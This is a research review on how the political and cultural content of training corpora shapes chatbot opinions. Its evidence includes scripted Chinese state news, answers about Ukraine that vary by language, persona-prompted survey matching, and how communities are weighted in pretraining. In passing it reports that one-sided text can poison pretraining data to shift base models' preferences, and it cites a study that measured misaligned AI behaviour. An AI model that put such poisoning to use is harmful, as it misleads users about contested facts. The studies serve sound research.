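The proportions of different outlooks in a corpus may not affect what a finished chatbot says. Nobody seems to have tested, for example, whether doubling the amount of text by people who think children must nurse their parents would make a chatbot more likely to tell a user to take in their ailing father. The closest evidence concerns party politics and governments, because researchers can label a text as favouring one side and then check which side a model takes.

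### Political text in six training datasets

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the political lean of six datasets used to train three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose these models because their training data don't overlap. They analysed between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. They used two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most neutral documents had nothing to do with politics.

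| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Comparisons | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

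Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The post-training data contain less political text than the web corpora, but that text is much more one-sided.

The classifiers' mistakes probably make the leftward lean look smaller than it is. On news articles that people had already labelled, they correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and they often labelled the rest neutral. The total amount of political text is less certain, because the classifiers also labelled 14% of neutral news articles as left- or right-leaning. Ordinary web pages should be easier to classify, but if the classifiers mislabelled even 1% of Dolma 3's neutral documents as left-leaning, those documents would make up about a quarter of its left-leaning total.

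"Left-leaning" also depends on the point of comparison. The classifiers' instructions defined the two sides by the views of American Democrats and Republicans, so an article favouring public health insurance might count as left-leaning even if it came from a country where every major party supports such insurance. The web corpora also lean left about as much as American online news does. Of the labelled articles, which came from the 94 most-visited American news sites, 1,148 leaned left and 627 right, a ratio of 1.83. The corpora may therefore lean left because the people who publish about politics do, whatever quality filters the developers used.

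### Comparing the text with the models' answers

Ceron and colleagues next tested whether the models' opinions matched the text. They took 239 statements from websites that help Europeans decide how to vote, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. Each model answered every statement 2,160 times, across 72 combinations of wording and instructions. The researchers averaged the answers into a score for each of eight policies, from −1 for consistent opposition to 1 for consistent support.

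To score the training data, another language model judged whether each political document supported or opposed each policy. The score for a policy was

$$S = \frac{n_{support} - n_{oppose}}{n_{support} + n_{oppose}}$$

where $n_{support}$ and $n_{oppose}$ are the numbers of documents on each side. If 80 documents support a larger welfare state and 20 oppose it, the score is 0.6.

The models' scores and the datasets' scores had an average correlation of 0.88 across seven pairings of a model with its training data. The weakest correlation was Pythia's, at 0.66, which isn't statistically significant. Pythia is a base model, and many of its answers were unusable.

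Almost any left-leaning model would correlate highly with any left-leaning text on these policies, so the correlation of 0.88 is not strong evidence that models copy their corpora. It is based on only eight policies. The models generally supported four of them, including environmental protection and a larger welfare state, and opposed three others, including restrictions on migration. Two left-leaning sources will tend to agree on all seven, even if one didn't learn from the other.

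The web corpora are also too similar to show whether models follow their own training data. Their policy scores correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. Falcon 2's scores correlate at 0.88 with those of RefinedWeb. If RefinedWeb and Dolma 3 correlate at 0.96, Falcon 2's scores must also correlate at 0.71 or more with those of Dolma 3, which its developers didn't use. Researchers would need to compare models trained on corpora that lean in different directions.

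Ceron and colleagues compared OLMo 3 at different stages of training. The base model already leaned the same way as the finished versions, and the correlation rose only from 0.91 to 0.96 after training on example answers. They infer that pretraining had already produced the match. This inference is reasonable for the direction of the model's opinions but not for their strength, because doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged. On five of the eight policies, the example answers expressed a significantly stronger stance than the web text did. Training on them could therefore have strengthened the model's opinions, consistent with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that models move towards the most common stance in their example answers.

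*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of C4, suggests that the lean varies by subject. It had language models judge text on 15 political topics while playing people with different perspectives. The text leaned strongly left on gender equality, abortion and LGBTQ rights but was fairly balanced on economics. Ceron and colleagues' corpora, however, leaned against free-market policies, about twice as strongly in The Pile and RefinedWeb as in OLMo 3's data. The studies used different corpora and defined topics differently, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement. A single ratio of left to right would hide differences between subjects, and could hardly describe a community that is conservative about abortion and left-wing about wages.

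### Scripted news in Chinese training text

Researchers can learn more by changing a model's training data. In an early study, Feng et al. (2023) traced political opinions from training data to language models, and then to the models' errors in detecting hate speech and misinformation. These errors can also affect later corpora, because developers use such detectors to decide which pages to keep.

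The most thorough work since then concerns news articles that Chinese authorities script and many outlets then print. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies of whether such text affects what models say.

In the first study, researchers searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared five-word sequences with scripted news or with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. They found 3.1 million matches, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents. The share was much higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24%.

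A community's overall share of text can be misleading. A source that supplies under 2% of a language's text can supply almost a quarter of the training text on a political subject, and a model's answers about that subject will depend more on the second share than the first.

Commercial developers don't disclose their corpora, so the second study looked for indirect signs of the same text. It gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. The models completed them correctly 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. This suggests the companies trained on such text, although the models could have learned some official slogans from critics who quoted them.

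### Training a model on 6,400 more articles

For the third study, Waight and colleagues ran an experiment in which they continued pretraining Meta's open 13-billion-parameter model, Llama 2, on state-coordinated articles. They then asked the original and retrained models about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics. After as few as 6,400 articles, the retrained model's answer was the more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese. If the articles had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%.

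Extra Chinese text on any subject might have had this effect, because a model trained on more Chinese may reflect the attitudes of people who write in Chinese or become better at writing polite answers. To test this, the researchers trained other copies of the model on unscripted articles from state-controlled media and on general Chinese web pages. Scripted news had the largest effect, unscripted state news a smaller one, and general web pages the smallest, so the language alone can't explain the result. The control may even understate the state's influence, since the general web pages had been subject to censorship and probably included some scripted news.

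The effect spread to questions in other languages, especially those with similar writing systems. The researchers attribute this to shared tokens. Text in one language can therefore change the answers a model gives to a community whose members don't read that language.

This is the best causal evidence that the source of a model's training text changes the opinions it expresses, but the conditions favoured a large effect. The model was trained on the articles last and in one concentrated batch, whereas normal pretraining would scatter them among hundreds of millions of other documents. Meta had also trained Llama 2 mostly on English, so its original training data included relatively little Chinese text to counteract the new articles. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a slightly warmer tone counts the same as a complete reversal. The comparison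 was with the base model, so it doesn't show whether the effect would survive post-training.

### Asking the same question in two languages

The next two studies tested finished chatbots, which have been through post-training, by asking them the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each came from. For questions about China, they judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, their choices were no different from chance. The pattern also appeared with questions that real users had asked chatbots and with questions about Russia and North Korea.

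The results match the mixture formula's prediction if the prompt's language acts as a cue, but they don't show that scripted news is the reason. People who write in Chinese may write more favourably about their government because they support it, fear the censors, or are publishing text that officials wrote for them. A developer might also have used different example answers in the two languages.

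The sixth study compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of one of their official languages. Where the press was less free, models gave more pro-government answers in the country's own language than in English. Where the press was freest, there was little difference, and in some cases the local-language answers were slightly more critical. This makes an explanation specific to Chinese less likely. But this is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much independent text exists in their languages.

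Waight and colleagues ran these tests in 2023 and 2024, so they repeated the main ones on current models. Messing, a co-author, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries. Every current model they tested was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed phrases from state media far more often than the older ones, as one would expect of larger models, which memorise more of everything.

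DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China of nine models in both languages. Even in English, it used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". The language of the prompt can't explain that, so DeepSeek's choice of pretraining text or its post-training must be at least part of the reason. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) found that the language of the prompt mattered most on China-related issues, while the model's country of origin better predicted differences on American governance and foreign policy.

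Scripted news makes a government's views look like those of its population. A model that expresses approval of a country's leaders in that country's language represents its speakers accurately if most of them do approve, but misrepresents them if the approval comes from articles that officials dictated. Auditing the model's answers can't show which is the case, and a survey may not either where people are afraid to criticise the government.

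### Answers about the war in Ukraine

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested three current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the war in Ukraine, a subject on which governments disagree. The models were prompted in 112 languages and rated their agreement with 20 statements. Each pro-Russian statement had a pro-Ukrainian counterpart. One pair attributed the invasion mainly to Russia's concern for its security in one statement and to its ambition to dominate Ukraine in the other. The score was the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, and could range from −100 to 100.

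The score was negative in every language, meaning that the models sided with Ukraine, but its size varied. It was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. Chupilkin also gave each country the average score of its official languages. In countries with scores closer to zero, people tended to have a better opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and governments tended to vote less often for UN resolutions supporting Ukraine (0.38 across 183). Among 41 donor countries, those with more negative scores tended to have given Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71).

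Some of this variation may be unrelated to attitudes to Russia. The score closest to zero was −27, in Sango, a language spoken in the Central African Republic that has very little text online. A model that barely understood the statements might rate both sides about equally, which would also give a score near zero. But a shortage of text can't explain the scores in Mandarin or Russian, which both have plenty.

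The shared lean towards Ukraine suggests that something other than the text in each language makes the answers favour Ukraine overall. The cause could be post-training, in which developers apply mainly the same principles to every language, or what the models learned from English. The language then makes the answer more or less favourable to Ukraine. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in the training data may explain the differences between languages, but didn't trace them to any particular text and says that a proper test would involve changing the data.

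### State media in smaller languages

The amount of text that governments supply varies enormously by language. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and its multilingual successor for pages from news outlets that governments own, fund or heavily influence, and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. They used an existing database to separate outlets whose content the state controls from editorially independent ones, such as the BBC. The table lists some of the languages in which state media are most prominent.

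| Language | Share of all pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

Li, Haider and colleagues found that pages from state media outlets' own websites made up 1.0% of the Russian data and 0.2% of the Chinese data. The Chinese figure is about an eighth of the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The two studies used different corpora, but they also used different methods, because Waight and colleagues counted matching text wherever it appeared. Much of the influence of state media may therefore come from other sites that reprint it, and a developer who blocked the official sites would miss those copies.

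A high figure can include text from a government other than the community's own. In 2025 the database reclassified the US Agency for Global Media as controlled. That agency runs Radio Free Asia, which has long published in Uyghur and is sharply critical of Beijing. The controlled Uyghur pages could therefore include text from two governments with opposite views of the Uyghurs. Whichever government is the source, people with a stake in how the world sees the community wrote a large part of the text available for training a model in its language.

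In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mainly because independent outlets' pages became rarer. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. Controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages, while independent ones fell from 0.22% to about 0.01%. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the sharp change after mid-2024 to publishers that refused crawlers, most of them independent. Applying the 2025 labels to every year somewhat exaggerates the trend. With the 2022 labels, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rises from 33% to 82%.

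The amount of text from state outlets doesn't directly determine a model's opinions. Li, Haider and colleagues compared 215,984 English-language articles from Russian state outlets with 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. Yet the models in Chupilkin's test sided with Ukraine in every language. State outlets supply only a small part of the English text about the war, and most other English-language coverage presumably takes Ukraine's side.

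The dataset's makers did test whether state media can sway a model, but they put the articles in the prompt instead of the training data. They asked four older models, including GPT-4o, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. When a model received articles from one claimant's state media, its answers shifted towards that country's claim, most of all when the articles were in English. This shift is a risk for chatbots that search the web before answering, but it is weak evidence about what models learn in pretraining.

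### Training from scratch on different corpora

Testing whether a community's share of the text affects a finished model would require pretraining otherwise identical models on corpora with different shares, then giving them all the same post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this for a different subject, pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. Misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against what people want from the model, fell from 45% to 9% when they added documents about well-behaved AI. Post-training weakened the effects but did not remove them.

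Results from smaller models are less encouraging. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that a very small amount of one-sided text about companies shifted the preferences of base models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. In the larger of these models, most of the shift disappeared after fine-tuning. The two experiments differ in subject, amount of added text and post-training, so either could be the better guide to what happens with a community's values.

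An experiment on values could use the question about the ailing father. Researchers would need two communities whose views they knew from surveys. They would then build several corpora of the same size, each with a different share of text from the second community. The rest of the text would have to cover the same subjects in a similar style, or the models might differ because one was trained on more text about old age. Each corpus would need several training runs to show how much the results vary by chance. The researchers would ask every model the question before and after post-training, with and without a cue to the community.

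The four views of web training predict different results. In the earlier example, community B's texts mostly reject a duty to nurse parents, while community A's mostly accept it. If B's share of the corpus rose from 10% to 50%, a perfectly fitted base model given no cue would affirm the duty 45% of the time, down from 73%. If the prompt included a phrase 20 times more likely in B's text, the rate would fall from 32% to 13%. A large drop without a cue would support the view that whoever writes the most sets the default. If cued models gave B's answer accurately even when B's share was tiny, that would support the view that one model can represent many outlooks. If small models failed to reproduce B's answer until B's share passed some threshold, limited capacity would be the likelier explanation. If all the models gave the same answer after post-training, the make-up of the corpus would matter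 much less than the developers' later choices.

Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with models of several sizes, because the existing evidence on the effect of size is mixed. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning removed more of the effect of the pretraining text in larger models. But in Waight and colleagues' tests of commercial chatbots, the gap between answers in Chinese and English grew with model size. The largest model in any of the training experiments has 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots probably have.

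## Can a community's own views be drawn out of a shared model?

A model can learn from a community's text and still describe that community poorly when asked. Researchers usually test this with opinion surveys. They ask a model a question that real people have answered, once without a cue and once with one such as "You are a Republican", and check whether the cue brings the model's answers closer to the group's.

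### Measuring the distance

A common measure is the Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest amount of probability that must move to turn one spread of answers into the other, multiplied by how many places it moves along the scale. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned it into a score:

$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(D_m(q), D_g(q))}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

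Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $D_m$ and $D_g$ are the model's and the group's distributions of answers, $W$ is the distance between them, and $N_q$ is the number of possible answers. A perfect match scores 1.

Suppose 60% of a community agree strongly that children must care for ailing parents, 30% agree, 10% disagree and nobody disagrees strongly. For a model that always answers "agree", 60% of the probability has to move one place up the scale and 10% one place down. The distance is 0.7, so the score is 1 − 0.7/3, or 0.77. A model that always answers "disagree strongly" scores 0.17. But a model that picks among the four answers at random, with equal probability, scores 0.67, so a score of 0.7 is only slightly better than random answering.

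Other studies use total variation distance, which measures how much probability must move but ignores how far. By that measure, the ignorant model (0.4) scores better than the one that always agrees (0.7), so the choice of measure can change which model looks better.

### The first large tests

Santurkar and colleagues asked nine models 1,498 questions from American polls and compared their answers with those of 60 demographic groups. When not prompted to answer as a particular group, most models differed from the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Every model poorly represented the views of people aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

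The team then tried to steer the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. Most models moved a little closer to each group, but by about the same amount for all of them, so they still matched the same groups worst. Even this gain is probably an overestimate, because the researchers tried three kinds of cue and, for each question, counted whichever came closest to the group's real answers. A user who doesn't already know a group's views can't pick the best cue like this.

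For *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked a chatbot made by Anthropic 2,556 questions from international surveys. By default, its answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When the prompt asked how someone from China or Russia would respond, the answers became most similar to those of people in that country.

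A model's answers can match a community's more closely on average and still portray it badly. About 31% of Russians say sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 42% say it is acceptable. When answering as a Russian, the chatbot gave "unacceptable" a probability of 74% and "acceptable" 0.5%, and cited Orthodox morality and traditional family values in its explanation. It missed the most common Russian answer and made Russians look far more uniform than they are.

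Those models are long obsolete, but later ones had similar trouble. *SimBench* (2025), by Hu, Baumann and colleagues, tested 45 models on 20 datasets from surveys and experiments. A score of 100 meant a perfect match with people's answers, and 0 meant no better than assigning every answer equal probability. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Larger and more knowledgeable models did better, so today's models would probably score higher.

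Five of the stronger models scored lower when asked about a particular group instead of the general population. Their scores fell by 1.2 points for groups defined by gender and 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice. Hu and colleagues had picked questions on which groups differ most, so these drops are close to a worst case. Even so, they suggest that models are more likely to misrepresent the views of a small religious community than those of women or men.

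### Describing a person in the prompt

A cue's wording can matter as well as its content. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) gave five open chatbots the same facts about a person in nine ways. A prompt might say "You are a Hispanic woman", use a name such as Ms. Garcia, or include a mock interview in which the person states her race and gender. When the chatbots wrote self-descriptions, names and interviews produced fewer stereotypes, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding about names.

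Names helped less with survey answers. In the best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the average distance from real answers was 0.14 with a direct instruction and 0.12 with an interview that stated race and gender. With a name, it was 0.14 in every format. Random answers scored 0.25. A name may keep a model from writing a caricature but give it little information about what the group thinks.

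Two much larger models, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, did worse than random answers. Llama had apparently learned what most people in a group think, since it was good at finding the majority's opinion. But 88% of the time it put over 99.9% of its probability on a single answer, which left almost none for the opinions of the rest of the group.

### Asking in the community's language

A user may never describe themselves but will usually write in their own language, which could indicate whose views to reflect. This cue failed when Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. The chatbot's answers in Russian were still more like Americans' than Russians'. The chatbot had learned mostly from English text, so it may have had little else to draw on.

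Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, tested whether models reproduce a country's values more accurately when more text is available in its language. They put 94 questions from the World Values Survey to two OpenAI models in 21 languages, each paired with a country. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the country's average survey response by at least half of that average. The language's share of websites, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 44% of the variation in error rates for GPT-4o and 72% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times higher for the languages with the least text than for those with the most.

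These percentages are weaker evidence about text than they seem. Answers were furthest from the survey in countries such as Ethiopia and Tajikistan, which also have little press freedom, and Kazemi and colleagues point out that people there may not write what they think. The error rule also counts some small misses as errors while ignoring larger ones. On a ten-point scale, answering 3 when the real average is 2 counts as an error, but answering 5 when it is 8 does not. And every prompt named the country as well as using its language, so the study can't isolate the effect of language.

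Newer studies separate the two cues better. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) found that prompts in English and in local languages both scored about 47.5% on a test of cultural sensitivity, but the results differed by country. Local languages worked better for Spain, France and Germany, while English worked better for Türkiye, Korea, India and Japan. Seven countries are too few for a firm conclusion, but the suggested explanation is that detailed writing about non-European societies is mostly in English. If so, a prompt in English may score well by drawing on outsiders' accounts, which are a poor substitute for the members' own.

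*Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 16 languages and found that the position a model treats as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt. The shifts did not reliably follow speakers' answers in the World Values Survey on any of 14 topics, though with so few languages, the study could easily have missed a modest link. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that models differ in how much they respond to the prompt's language and to a stated country, but it used only ten prompts. The tests on China's leaders and the war in Ukraine also found that language changes what models say, but a user can't count on it to bring out their own community's views.

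### Training on the community's answers

If a prompt isn't enough, a developer can train the model further. To build PLURAL, Agarwal and colleagues selected 100 people from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey. Language models turned each person's survey answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that didn't. This produced about 500,000 comparisons.

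The team used DPO to train a separate copy of a small Llama model for each of five countries. They tested the copies on 900 dilemmas from a different framework, GLOBE, which describes societies on nine dimensions such as assertiveness and deference to power. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the averages with each country's actual GLOBE scores. Training reduced the error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Naming the user's country in the original model's prompt reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%, a change that could be due to chance. Even adding the country's GLOBE scores to the prompt didn't reliably help.

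People also noticed the difference in a blind comparison, where evaluators chose the reply "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. They preferred the trained model to the original 72% of the time in India and 71% in Japan, but only 58% in Brazil, which isn't statistically significant. Some of the 176 evaluators instead compared the trained model with one trained on Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment data, which it beat 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil.

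These percentages would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most. The evaluators were also mostly young and male, and GLOBE's scores come from middle managers.

The five trained models also remained much more alike than the five countries are, so a model can move a quarter of the way towards India's views and still give similar answers to the Brazil model. The models kept only about 18% of the variation between countries, or 30% with supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO.

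PLURAL's training supplied the countries' views and produced five models in place of one, so it doesn't show that those views were already in the shared model. The people surveyed ticked boxes but wrote none of the replies, and language models invented the situations and the arguments. A test with GLOBE's averages can't show whether an Indian would argue that way.

### Recognising what an online forum values

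Nationality defines a community only roughly, and a model might do better with a group whose own writing it has read in bulk. Reddit forums are a good test of this. For VASTU, Goyal and colleagues collected 75,000 comments from 15 forums and asked models to distinguish comments in the top 5% by votes from those in the bottom 70%. Their main measure is the chance that a model ranks a popular comment above an ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5.

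GPT-4o scored 0.62 when the prompt described the forum and included the comment being answered. Given the same information, Gemma 3, a far smaller model, scored 0.71 after training on each forum's votes. With simple prompts, the models without this training missed over 80% of the popular comments. In a sample of GPT-4o's mistakes, it often rated comments lower for being short or for swearing.

The best result, 0.74, came from classifiers trained separately on each forum, but a single classifier trained on all 15 forums scored 0.73. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning what Reddit users reward in general, and VASTU is only weak evidence that each forum needs its own model. Votes also depend on when someone comments and who sees the comment, and these comments date from 2016 and 2017. A model that can't predict the votes may still have learned what the members care about.

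### Base models and the spread of opinion

Karouzos and colleagues found that base models give more varied answers than the chatbots built from them, but they had no human answers for comparison. Santurkar and colleagues, who had such answers from surveys, had already found that OpenAI's most heavily post-trained model typically put over 99% of its probability on one answer, and that its answers were further from the American public's than those of OpenAI's base models.

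*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that earlier studies had mixed up. In emulation, a model answers many times as an individual member of a group, and researchers add up the answers. In estimation, it estimates the percentage of the group that would give each answer. The study tested three base models and their post-trained versions on 59 questions about economics, for the American public and six groups within it. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from real answers, so lower is better. Giving all four answers equal probability scores 0.582.

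| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Base models were better at emulation in every case. They shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. On this evidence, a chatbot playing a Republican exaggerates how Republicans differ from other groups, yet it usually gives a better estimate than its base model of how opinion is split among Republicans.

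Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same gap in GPT-4o. They described a person to the model by six facts, such as age, income and party, and asked the same question 50 times. In 57% of cases, all 50 answers were identical. Those six facts fit thousands of people who disagree with one another, so the answers should have varied, even though any one person would mostly repeat herself. When the researchers combined answers from 100 such descriptions, the total variation distance from real opinion was 0.46. When they asked GPT-4o for the percentages directly, the distance was 0.22.

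Post-training seems to cause much of this. Jang and colleagues told models to give answers in set proportions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. OLMo 2's average error rose at each stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Further pretraining of another model, mostly on code, did not cause a similar rise.

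Post-training makes models worse at only some tasks involving opinion. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), post-trained models did at least as well as their base models on questions about how populations divide, though all did poorly. Hu and colleagues compared 13 such pairs and found that post-training helped on questions where people mostly agree and hurt on those that divide them most. It would probably help with Chinese views on caring for parents, where 98% agree, and hurt with a question that divides a country evenly.

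A finished chatbot often holds more knowledge of a community's disagreements than its role-playing reveals, and asking it what percentage of the community holds each view draws out more of that knowledge. But these estimates are also biased. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), models predicted how people in 90 societies would judge everyday behaviour, and every model made the societies look more alike than they are. Prompting in local languages didn't fix this. Percentages are also little use to someone who wants advice from within their own tradition about a problem with their father.

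### What a good survey score leaves open

Several of these tests compare averages. If half a country answers 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half answers 9, a model that always answers 5 matches the average but represents nobody. That model would pass both Kazemi and colleagues' test and the GLOBE test. Comparing full distributions of answers avoids this problem, though errors about subgroups can still cancel out, as in the pooled Chinese and Dutch example.

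A model can also match a community's answers but give the wrong reasons for them. Two people may agree that children must care for their elderly parents, one because God commands it and the other because the nearest nursing home is 200 miles away. A multiple-choice survey doesn't record that difference, so a model can score perfectly on it and still give a religious community secular arguments for its beliefs.

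*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) criticises a popular test that uses ten questions in English to place models on Inglehart and Welzel's map. Models from the United States, Europe and China all land near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and an Arabic model doesn't move towards Arab values. The paper concludes that these results may reflect the ten questions more than the models' training data. Hu and colleagues also found that models match people's stated opinions better than their choices in moral dilemmas and gambles. A model that matches a community's stated opinions may therefore still mispredict what its members would do.

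Surveys also need enough respondents to give reliable figures, which rules out most small communities. Nobody has polled the members of a typical rural congregation on egg freezing or on what a daughter owes her father. To find out whether a model's answers reflect their views, a developer would have to show them the answers and ask.

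## How much weight each community should get, and who should decide

Even a developer who asked every community for its views would have to decide how much each community's answer counts. The problem arises whenever a model gives default advice to people who haven't said who they are. Unless someone intervenes, a base model's default depends on each community's share of the training text.

Suppose a country has three communities. The largest has 70% of the population and wrote 90% of the corpus, the middle one has 25% and wrote 9%, and the smallest has 5% and wrote 1%. In the largest community's texts, 80% of answers to the question "Must children nurse their ailing parents?" are yes, compared with 50% in the middle one's and 10% in the smallest one's. The table shows how often a perfectly fitted base model would answer yes under three ways of weighting the communities, when the prompt doesn't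 indicate a community.

| Weighting | Largest | Middle | Smallest | Yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By text written | 90% | 9% | 1% | 77% |
| By population | 70% | 25% | 5% | 69% |
| Equally | 33% | 33% | 33% | 47% |

### Counting text, people or communities

The best argument for weighting communities by how much text they have online is that nobody has to rank them, so no company or government can favour its own. This weighting also produces the most accurate model of written language, which suits a translator or a historian. But a community's share of the text depends on who has internet access, which sites the crawler visits and what the filters delete. These factors are unrelated to whose advice is good or how many people agree with it.

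Weighting by population gives every person the same influence, including people who never post. That is a good principle for elections, where everyone has to live with one result, but chatbot users don't all need the same answer. A community with 5% of the population would also lose whenever it disagreed with the rest. Each community's weight also depends on which population one counts. The Netherlands has about 0.2% of the world's people and China about 17%, so Dutch views would barely affect a model weighted by world population, even in its answers to Dutch users.

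Giving every community equal weight stops large communities from outvoting small ones on everything. It may also protect against mistakes that most people share. For example, opposition to slavery was once a minority view in many places. But each member of the smallest community would count 14 times as much as each member of the largest.

Equal weighting would also make the smallest community's outlook easier to elicit. After a cue 20 times more likely in that community's text than in any other's, the model would give the community 91% of the weight, compared with 17% if communities were weighted by amount of text.

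### The limits of repeating scarce text

To give a small community more weight in pretraining, a developer usually shows the model its text more often. The number of passes through community $g$'s text is

$$R_g = \frac{v_g}{s_g}\cdot\frac{D}{U}$$

where $v_g$ is the weight the developer wants, $s_g$ is the community's text share, $D$ is the number of tokens the model reads in training and $U$ is the number in the corpus. If $D$ and $U$ are the same, equal weighting counts the smallest community's text about 33 times its natural share, so the model reads it 33 times. It reads the middle community's text 3.7 times and only 37% of the largest community's text. Weighting by population takes five passes through the smallest community's text. A developer who needs only a tenth as many tokens as the corpus contains can divide all these numbers by ten.

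Repetition has limits because it adds no new information. On a first pass, a model lowers its loss on a page mainly by learning patterns that also help with other pages. On later passes, it can lower the loss by memorising the wording. A model trained on one sermon 33 times may reproduce it perfectly but still predict poorly what the same preacher would say about another topic, such as egg freezing.

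*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gave an early estimate that repeating text brings worthwhile gains for up to about 16 passes, after which the returns fall very quickly. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared models that reread text with same-sized models that read fresh text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. Repeated text fell to half the value of fresh text after four or five passes in shorter training runs and after about ten in the longest. With a fixed corpus of a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

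Those figures come from repeating an entire corpus, whereas equal weighting repeats only the scarce part. Chai and Xiong also found that concentrating the same amount of repetition on fewer samples made models worse, which is evidence against heavy reweighting.

However, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, found that scarce text can usefully be repeated more times when it is mixed with plenty of other text. They trained models on 200 million tokens of Arabic. With Arabic alone and standard settings, the best number of passes was 69 for their smallest model but only 7 for their largest, which had 1.43 billion parameters. When they mixed in English, the largest model got its best test score after about 46 passes through the Arabic, or 9.2 billion tokens.

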